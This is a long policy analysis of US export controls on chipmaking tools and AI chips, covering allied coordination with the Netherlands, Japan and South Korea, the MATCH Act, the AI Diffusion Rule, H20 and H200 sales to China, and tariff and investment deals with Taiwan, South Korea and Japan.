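On 29 August 2025, four days after South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, met Trump at the White House, the Commerce Department announced that it would end this status in 120 days. It called the status a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade their technology. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. Shortly before the deadline, it granted both companies annual licences for 2026 instead.

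The factories kept operating, so the immediate damage was small. But memory factories take years to plan and pay for, and Samsung and SK Hynix now need the Commerce Department's approval every year to supply their plants in China. If the department lets those plants fall behind, some of the gain may go to China's own memory makers, CXMT and YMTC. South Korea's arrangement looks the least like a negotiated bargain of the three. The Netherlands and Japan earned their exemptions by passing controls, whereas American officials gave South Korean companies a permission and then withdrew it.

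### Whether the controls slowed China down

The best evidence that the controls have slowed China's chipmakers is their lack of EUV machines. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, using a "7-nanometre" process. The term names a generation of technology, not a measurement, and TSMC had begun mass production of that generation in 2018. SMIC has since got closer to a 5-nanometre process by making repeated passes with DUV machines, but TSMC started mass production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025.

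For AI, the number of chips matters as much as their quality. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler was defending his own department's policy, and the estimate is now old. But low output is consistent with how the chips are made, since each extra pass through a DUV machine takes time and creates more chances for a defect.

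China's spending on chipmaking equipment still rose from about 28 billion dollars in 2022 to about 50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, although that includes foreign-owned factories. China's own toolmakers also grew quickly. Naura, the largest, roughly doubled its sales over the same two years. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that further limits would only speed up Chinese competitors. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Naura's growth is consistent with his view.

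It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. The Chinese government was already spending heavily on replacing foreign chip technology by 2014, long before the October 2022 rules. But the controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers, which had preferred proven foreign tools, a reason to try domestic ones. Chinese firms have moved fastest in etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* places their technology at or near the level that advanced chips require. They are much further behind in lithography. A Chinese laboratory had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by 2025, but the machine had not yet made working chips.

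The controls seem to have worked best where one allied company had no competitor, and worst where firms in several countries made similar tools. Even the EUV ban may not have kept all of the technology out of China. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that American officials were worried about this, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had to answer questions about the report in parliament. Chinese engineers could learn a great deal by taking apart a single machine, though it would not give China an EUV industry.

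### Servicing and the MATCH Act

The largest remaining difference between American and allied controls is servicing. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers may not maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk says this work can bring in up to a quarter of a company's income. Toolmakers keep engineers at these factories full time to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would all stop working within a year if the engineers left.

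The effect could well be smaller. Most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same job for a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, for example, and replacements usually come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might be able to supply them. ChinaTalk admits that nobody really knows how this would turn out.

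In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to close the gap, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China and write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies into law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the US government would impose its own on their companies.

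The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), an early text, details the mechanism and sets a longer deadline of 240 days. American officials would first list the machines that China cannot replace and the factories that matter most. They would then ask allied governments to ban sales of those machines to all of China, and to require licences for servicing anything in the listed factories. At the deadline, they would have to tell Congress which allies had not complied. The commerce secretary would then have to extend American controls to those countries' machines, but could delay once by up to 60 days.

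These controls would cover machines with any American content, not only those above the 25 per cent threshold that protected ASML's sale in 2018. The heads of the agencies involved could lift them for an ally that adopted the same controls, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own. This would turn what happened with the two older ASML models, where the Dutch could choose who issued the licences but not what they allowed, into a general rule.

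Supporters have a reasonable complaint about fairness. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the sponsors, says that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies. As the leakage calculation shows, American firms lose sales to their competitors because of that difference. The House text also requires that a delay not harm the technological lead of American companies over allied ones, so the bill protects an industry as well as national security.

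The bill could even reassure allies who fear that Trump will trade away the controls in talks with Xi, because a law would be harder to trade away than a regulation. ChinaTalk compares it to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which kept arms sales to Taiwan out of President Carter's negotiations with China. The comparison is imperfect because the House text would expire after five years.

The Dutch government has not been reassured. In June, Sjoerdsma went to Washington to raise his objections in person with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In November he told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua (2026, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*). He also said he would ask the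 US government not to enforce the bill if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it, and they might consider countermeasures, according to Ma (2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, citing Reuters).

Support in Congress for the MATCH Act nevertheless grew during November, helped by allegations that a company in Singapore had diverted Nvidia chips to China, although that case did not involve Dutch machines. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But on 8 December negotiators released a final text of the annual defence bill that included the MATCH Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to Techkoll's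 *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

The Dutch record is better than ChinaTalk suggests when it argues that years of negotiation have achieved little. The Dutch government stopped the EUV sale in 2019, introduced controls in 2023 and has tightened them several times since. It has been slow more than unwilling, and it talked publicly about countermeasures only when threatened with compulsion.

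### The Cold War precedent

From 1950 to 1994, Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept common lists of goods that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws. Exceptions for the most sensitive goods needed every member's consent, so the United States and Japan could block each other's sales of them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, gives its members no such veto, and the Dutch and Japanese cannot block American chip sales to China.

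Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. The companies hid the sale by describing the equipment as a simpler model. After the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Congress later restricted both companies' business in the United States, and Japan strengthened its export law. It is still uncertain how much the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter, since the Soviet navy had also learned from Americans spying for Moscow how easily its submarines could be tracked.

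American pressure worked in that case partly because Toshiba Machine had broken Japanese law, so the Japanese government could punish the company without giving up any of its own authority. American pressure had failed in 1982, when Ronald Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months.

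ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is less likely to cause that kind of revolt, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while chip tools matter mainly to a few companies. Sjoerdsma disagrees, and calls his opposition "a matter of national interest". The case is also legally closer to the pipeline than to Toshiba, since ASML has the Dutch government's permission to sell and service its DUV machines. The Soviet bloc was never an important customer for most Western toolmakers, whereas China accounted for about a third of ASML's sales in 2025.

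## Who may buy American AI chips

The Dutch and Japanese governments have some say over who gets chipmaking machines, but their countries are customers for finished AI chips, and the US government can decide how many each may buy. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and the foreign direct product rule extends US law to the ones TSMC makes in Taiwan. In its last full week in office, the Biden administration tried to use this power to ration chips across most of the world, including most of NATO.

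### Three groups of countries

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any country.

BIS then exempted companies from 18 countries and territories if they certified that they would not pass the chips on. The 18 were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under the existing restrictions. All other countries, including the other 17 EU members, went into a middle group with caps on computing power.

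BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table uses that figure to convert the main limits for the middle group into numbers of H200s.

| Who is buying | Limit in TPP | Roughly how many H200s |
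|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| A whole country, through ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country, if its government gives security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS chose the last limit to keep such clusters about twelve months behind the size that the most advanced models would need. To get a general authorisation to build abroad, American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country.

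BIS used two criteria for the top group. The government had to have measures against diversion, meaning the resale of chips to forbidden buyers, and local firms had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served security interests shared with the United States. Being an ally was not enough to qualify, and 19 of NATO's 32 members were in the middle group, while Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States, was in the top one. The limits also applied to chips that companies bought for use abroad, so a Polish company would have needed a licence for a large order even if the chips were going to a data centre in Berlin, although BIS would normally have granted it.

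### The objections and the defence

Henna Virkkunen and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day BIS released the rule. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling chips to all EU members without limits would serve American interests better. The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, where goods normally move freely, because moving a large batch of chips from Germany to Poland could have required American permission.

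Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also objected, and his government had particular reason to feel slighted. Poland spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member, much of it on American weapons. Yet BIS ranked it below Ireland, which is not in NATO.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not rely on American ones. Both companies stood to lose sales under the rule. Anthropic, which needs chips but does not sell them, supported the rule and wanted a lower limit on chip purchases without a licence.

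BIS defended the rule mainly as a way to stop leaks. It said Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips, so requiring licences in only some countries would push the trade into others. It also pointed out that anyone who steals a model's trained parameters can immediately copy them anywhere. The limits applied only to large clusters, and BIS published them three years ahead so companies could plan. People everywhere could still use American AI over the internet.

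This is a good argument for licensing but a weaker one for the caps. It explains why BIS wanted to know who was buying thousands of chips in Malaysia, but not why Poland should get the same allowance as Malaysia. The promise of access over the internet also didn't address the middle group's worry that their companies could use the best American models, but only American firms and a few others would have enough computing power to build competing models.

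### A withdrawal that took eighteen months

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions protests from industry and allies before the withdrawal. It is hard to tell which group had more influence, because Nvidia and the European Commission were asking for the same thing.

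BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, and in the meantime exporters had to guess which parts still applied. A 2023 requirement made exporters get a licence to send chips to companies headquartered in China, even for their operations in other countries, but the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the text around it. Some people in the industry thought Chinese subsidiaries abroad could now buy without a licence.

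On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along (CM Trade Law, 2026). The guidance did not order data centres to stop using chips they already had. Nobody seems to know how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries in the intervening year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Meanwhile, American officials were pressing the Dutch to close gaps in their controls on chipmaking machines.

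### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration wanted to promote AI exports instead of rationing them. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which would help groups of companies sell complete AI systems abroad. A full package includes chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for uses such as healthcare or farming. A buyer could get all of this from one American-led group. The order offered government loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk, and money for feasibility studies, mostly through existing agencies such as the Export-Import Bank.

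In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups for the American SI Exports Program, renamed because the department's documents now call AI "super intelligence" (SI). Nineteen companies lead the groups, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). American commercial officers abroad will promote the groups' packages, but selection does not come with a contract, and the announcement did not name any buyers. A second route was due to open on 30 November for companies that already have a specific foreign deal in mind. They need to supply only the parts the deal requires.

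The AI exports program helps alliances only if it gives buyers something they could not already get. Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn that officials could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. They want officials to use the program as a tool of foreign policy. Cheap loans could make a difference in poorer countries, though probably not in Japan or the Netherlands.

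Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the selected groups also get priority when the government reviews their exports. This priority is valuable mainly for exports to countries where a licence is required, so the government can make its own packages more attractive by requiring more licences.

### The Gulf deals

Trump was in Saudi Arabia, starting a tour of the Gulf, on the day the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule. The rule had placed Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the middle group. By the end of the week, both countries had announced AI projects that would have been very hard to fit under the rule's caps.

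The UAE and the United States agreed on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. One year's shipments would have been about ten times what the Diffusion Rule ordinarily allowed a country over three years, and the chips would have been faster than H200s. In Saudi Arabia, Humain, a new state-backed company, planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

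American officials moved more slowly than the announcements suggested. The Commerce Department did not authorise sales to G42 and Humain themselves until November 2025, when it allowed each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with security and reporting conditions. By then the UAE had promised to invest 1.4 trillion dollars, more than twice its annual output, in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia had raised its pledge to almost a trillion.

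There is a strategic case for these sales. The Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of capital, and they might have built with Huawei if Washington had refused them. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment to satisfy American officials. But the deals also suggested to allies that offering money gets more chips than appealing to loyalty. Poland had complained as a loyal ally and got relief when the rule was dropped for everyone, while the Gulf monarchies used their money to negotiate for themselves and were promised far more chips than the rule had allowed Poland.

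### The H20 and the first revenue share

Nvidia designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is 2,368, just under a BIS threshold of 2,400, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia wrote off 4.5 billion dollars, mostly for chips it could no longer sell and parts it had committed to buy.

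In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had persuaded him to accept less. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis for the payment was doubtful.

The Chinese government then summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in the H20, and officials told large technology firms to avoid the chip. The *Financial Times* reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had offended Chinese leaders by saying on television that the aim was to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia sold only about 50 million dollars' worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

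### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but its total processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications.

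Sales must meet several conditions, which the law firm Pillsbury summarises. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each batch, so chips made in Taiwan pass through America on their way to China. This route also let the government collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff instead of an export tax, which the Constitution forbids.

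For each product, a seller may ship to China no more than half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell China up to 500,000. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have let Poland import under ordinary licences up to the end of 2027. Polish officials could reasonably find that difference strange, although the figure for China is a ceiling and not a forecast.

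Sales were slow to start. Chinese customs officials reportedly held up the H200 in January 2026, and the Chinese government let only some companies order it. In late February Nvidia said it had still earned nothing from H200 sales to China and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

### The restrictions of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could therefore train a model on thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre.

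Megaspeed, a Singapore company, brought scandal to the business of renting computing power to Chinese firms. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Days later, on 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a new rule.

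The rule controls the chips themselves rather than redefining renting as an export. Suppliers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster points out that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer across several sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted recommendation systems used by online shops and social media.

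The other main change affects countries that are not American adversaries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

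Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, welcomes this as an advantage for American business. He also presents the new rule as a great act of deregulation because it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and its caps. Both descriptions are fair for an American company or a buyer in Poland. But the rule adds a restriction for a data-centre owner in Singapore, where no licence requirement of this kind had been enforced.

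The Commerce Department also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It could respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements or blacklisting the companies involved (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote little of this rule itself. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

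### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

The argument for selling chips to China is that a total ban would protect Huawei from its strongest competitor. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA tools, and switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. If Chinese developers keep using CUDA, Huawei gets less revenue and less of the feedback it needs to improve, while Nvidia can spend its Chinese earnings on better chips.

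Selling chips to China will make its developers dependent on American hardware only if Chinese companies buy the chips and neglect domestic alternatives. The Chinese government can prevent both. It has already steered companies away from the H20, and it could let in just enough H200s to meet urgent needs while reserving the rest of the market for Huawei. American chips would then help Chinese developers through the years when Huawei cannot make enough, without keeping them dependent afterwards.

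China's weak orders in the first months slightly weaken the arguments both for and against selling it chips. Chips that China did not buy could neither make it dependent nor help it train better models. Allied governments still saw the offer, so the United States suffered some of the diplomatic damage from selling before it got much of the benefit.

### What the sales do to the case for restraint

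American officials ask the Dutch and Japanese to withhold machines so that Chinese factories cannot make good AI chips, but a Chinese company that buys an H200 gets the finished product. The H200 also contains South Korean memory. Under American controls on high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix generally needs a licence to sell its best memory in China, and is unlikely to get one. Nvidia, however, can buy the same memory, combine it with an American processor and apply to sell the finished chip there.

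Selling chips to China while withholding the machines that make them can be a consistent policy. A chip wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years, while a machine can produce chips for decades, so a government that wanted to keep China dependent would sell the chips and withhold the machines. The harder problem is that ASML and Tokyo Electron lose sales under this strategy, while Nvidia and the US Treasury gain revenue. SK Hynix earns something by selling memory to Nvidia, but the Chinese customers remain Nvidia's.

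The revenue share makes it even harder to ask allies for restraint. A 25 per cent payment does not make a dangerous chip safer, and if the chip is safe enough to sell, an ally might reasonably ask why its own exporters cannot have similar terms. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, greeted the November rule by saying that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). That was accurate, because the H200 is no longer among the most advanced. But the United States also presses the Dutch to restrict sales of older DUV machines, which are not ASML's most advanced either.

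### How steady American policy looks from abroad

Part of the policy has been steady, as the Biden and Trump administrations have both kept Nvidia's newest data-centre chips out of China since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, despite "fits and starts". The H200 decision is the main exception. The Japanese and Dutch governments can probably count on Washington to keep treating Chinese AI as a threat.

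Some American rules on chip exports have changed within months. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them by August in exchange for a fee. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced caps on chip exports to the middle group of countries, and the Trump administration dropped them in May, before companies had to comply. When an ally matches an American control, its companies lose customers who may never return. That loss is hard to justify if the United States may soon change the policy.

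In January 2025 EU commissioners asked to buy American chips without limits. By August the caps had gone, but in a joint statement with the United States the EU accepted that its access would depend on conditions. The EU said it planned to buy at least 40 billion dollars' worth of chips for its computing centres and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said only that it would "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place.

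Governments in Southeast Asia have less reason to think cooperation will be rewarded, because BIS put Singapore and Malaysia on its list despite the steps both had taken. In early 2025 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that Singapore had no duty to enforce another state's unilateral controls, but would not let companies use it to evade them. That February, Singapore's police charged three men in a case involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition, at the end of the year. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025.

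American officials could answer that these measures had not worked, and the allegations against Megaspeed support that view. Even so, BIS used a procedure that let it act before asking for comments, as Johnson (2026) describes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Biden administration had used the same procedure for the Diffusion Rule, but it gave companies four months to comply. Affected companies and governments can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

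The repeal of the Diffusion Rule was also only partial. BIS removed the caps but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. A later administration could still use that authority to cap Poland's chip purchases without an act of Congress or Poland's consent.

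## Tariffs and investment deals with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

American export rules determine who may buy American chips. The Trump administration also wants to influence where companies make chips, mainly by threatening tariffs. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan promised the United States about 1.4 trillion dollars in investment, loans and guarantees in return for lower tariffs. Much of this should go to chip factories and to power plants for AI data centres.

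### From subsidies to tariffs

The Biden administration paid companies to build chip factories in America. Under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, it awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants for its plants in Arizona. Trump thought this was a waste of money because he believed a high enough tariff would make companies build American factories at their own expense.

Trump based his tariffs on two laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the president wide powers over foreign trade in an emergency, and in 2025 Trump used it to tax goods from nearly every country. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 applies to particular products. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* explains, it lets the president charge duties to protect national security, based on an investigation by the Commerce Department. Trump has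 used it on cars, steel and, since January 2026, some chips.

In August 2025 Trump spoke of a chip tariff of about 100 per cent. The tariff he imposed the following January was 25 per cent and covered only processors within certain performance ranges. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) describes the exemption for chips going to American data centres as its most valuable. American AI companies therefore paid little, but the tariff applied to H200s bound for China.

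The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department had until 1 July to report on it but had published nothing by late August. On 2 September Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The new tariff could also cover servers and laptops, in which many foreign chips enter the country.

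Such a tariff would make the AI race more expensive for the United States. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Amazon among others, estimates that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the US economy 90 billion dollars a year and cause about 450 billion dollars' worth of planned capacity to be cancelled, delayed or built elsewhere. Its members would pay much of the tariff, so they have a reason to emphasise the harm. But even Bucci (2026), who thinks Trump's trade policy has worked, warns in *Trump needs a smarter play on chip tariffs* that broad chip tariffs could raise defence costs and help China. Threatening a tariff probably serves the administration better than imposing one, because the threat can attract factories without making American data centres more expensive.

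### What the Supreme Court changed

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The decision struck down the general tariffs that all three partners had bargained to reduce. Trump quickly replaced them under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent for up to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

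When the 150 days ran out in July, the US Trade Representative (USTR) turned to Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair trade practices. It put tariffs on 60 economies over goods made with forced labour, including 10 per cent on some Taiwanese products, as Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) reports. The South Korean rate is 12.5 per cent. USTR is also investigating industrial overcapacity in 16 economies and could add more duties. Korean officials worry that the total will exceed the 15 per cent they agreed with Washington, according to Ko's *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (2026).

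The court's ruling did not affect Section 232, so Trump could still impose tariffs on imported cars and chips. This probably explains why none of the three governments abandoned its deal after the ruling. Japan's six largest carmakers lost 2.4 trillion yen (roughly 16 billion dollars) in operating profit to the tariffs in the year to March 2026, according to *日美关税协议达成1年* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 观察者网. They lost this much even though the deal had cut the tariff on Japanese cars from 27.5 to 15 per cent.

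The partners' legal position is still weak. Congress has not approved any of the deals, and a foreign government probably could not enforce the 15 per cent ceiling in an American court. The promises also vary widely between partners.

| Partner | Promise | Rough share of the partner's 2025 GDP | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 250 billion dollars of company investment | 28% | The companies |
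| Taiwan | 250 billion dollars of government credit guarantees | 28% | Taiwanese companies apply for the credit |
| South Korea | 350 billion dollars | 19% | The US president, after consultation |
| Japan | 550 billion dollars | 13% | The US president, after consultation |

### Taiwan's agreement

Taiwan and the United States reached their agreement on 15 January 2026. Taiwanese companies will invest at least 250 billion dollars in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government will guarantee at least another 250 billion in credit for companies that follow them (Thompson Hine, 2026). The government pays out on a guarantee only if a borrower defaults, so it may never spend most of the second sum, although news reports often add the two together. Lutnick said the first sum included 100 billion dollars that TSMC had promised in March 2025.

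In return, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent, as International Trade Insights notes. A Taiwanese company building a chip factory in America may also import chips equal to 2.5 times the factory's planned output, free of Section 232 duties, during construction. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its output. For example, a company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. It would have to start another plant to keep the larger allowance.

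Taiwan and the United States completed a fuller text, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, in February, eight days before the Supreme Court ruling. Global Trade Alert's *US Administration's commitments under the U.S.-Chinese Taipei Agreement on Trade & Investment* (2026) gives no date for the American commitments to take effect. In June Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, was still asking American officials to settle the quotas and exemptions before imposing any broad chip tariff. She hoped they would hold off on the tariff until then, "the later the better", according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

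### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese worry less about tariffs than about what their country would lose if its chip factories moved. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from China. According to this idea, China would hesitate to attack because a war would cut off chips its own economy needs, and the United States would help defend the island because losing Taiwan's factories would be a disaster for American industry. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10 trillion dollars, a tenth of the world's annual output.

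Taiwan's chip industry already deters China less than it did before 2022, for reasons that have little to do with TSMC's factories in Arizona. American export controls stop TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers, so China would lose less by attacking, although it still buys many simpler chips from Taiwan. A government might also accept a huge economic loss for political reasons, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine and lost most of its European gas market.

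America's incentive to defend Taiwan for its chips depends more on where TSMC builds its factories. In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that Taiwan and the United States each make half of the chips that Americans need. He argued that if Taiwan made 95 per cent of them, the United States could not get the chips it would need to defend the island. Cheng said that Taiwan had not agreed to this split and would not. In January 2026 Lutnick asked for 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States and threatened a 100 per cent tariff on companies that did not build there. Cheng called the 40 per cent target impossible.

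Lutnick said on 6 December that American factories would supply half of the chips used in the United States, up from less than 2 per cent when Trump took office (EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*). He did not say when they would reach that share. This target is easier on Taiwan than the January target of moving 40 per cent of the supply chain, which would take existing suppliers and engineers from Taiwan. The United States could meet the new target by building factories while Taiwan's own output kept growing.

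Taiwan's government also limits what TSMC can move abroad. Taiwanese companies must keep their newest manufacturing processes at home, and in late 2025 officials said that factories abroad should be two generations behind, rather than one as before. TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, so a one-generation gap would allow 3-nanometre chips in Arizona, but a two-generation gap would allow only the 5-nanometre family, which includes the 4-nanometre chips that TSMC already makes there. The exact limit depends on whether officials count TSMC's intermediate versions of each process as generations.

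### TSMC's progress in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and planned to open it in 2024. A shortage of specialised workers delayed the project, but the factory started volume production of 4-nanometre chips at the end of 2024. The company says the share of working chips is about as high as in Taiwan. Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5 and 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan.

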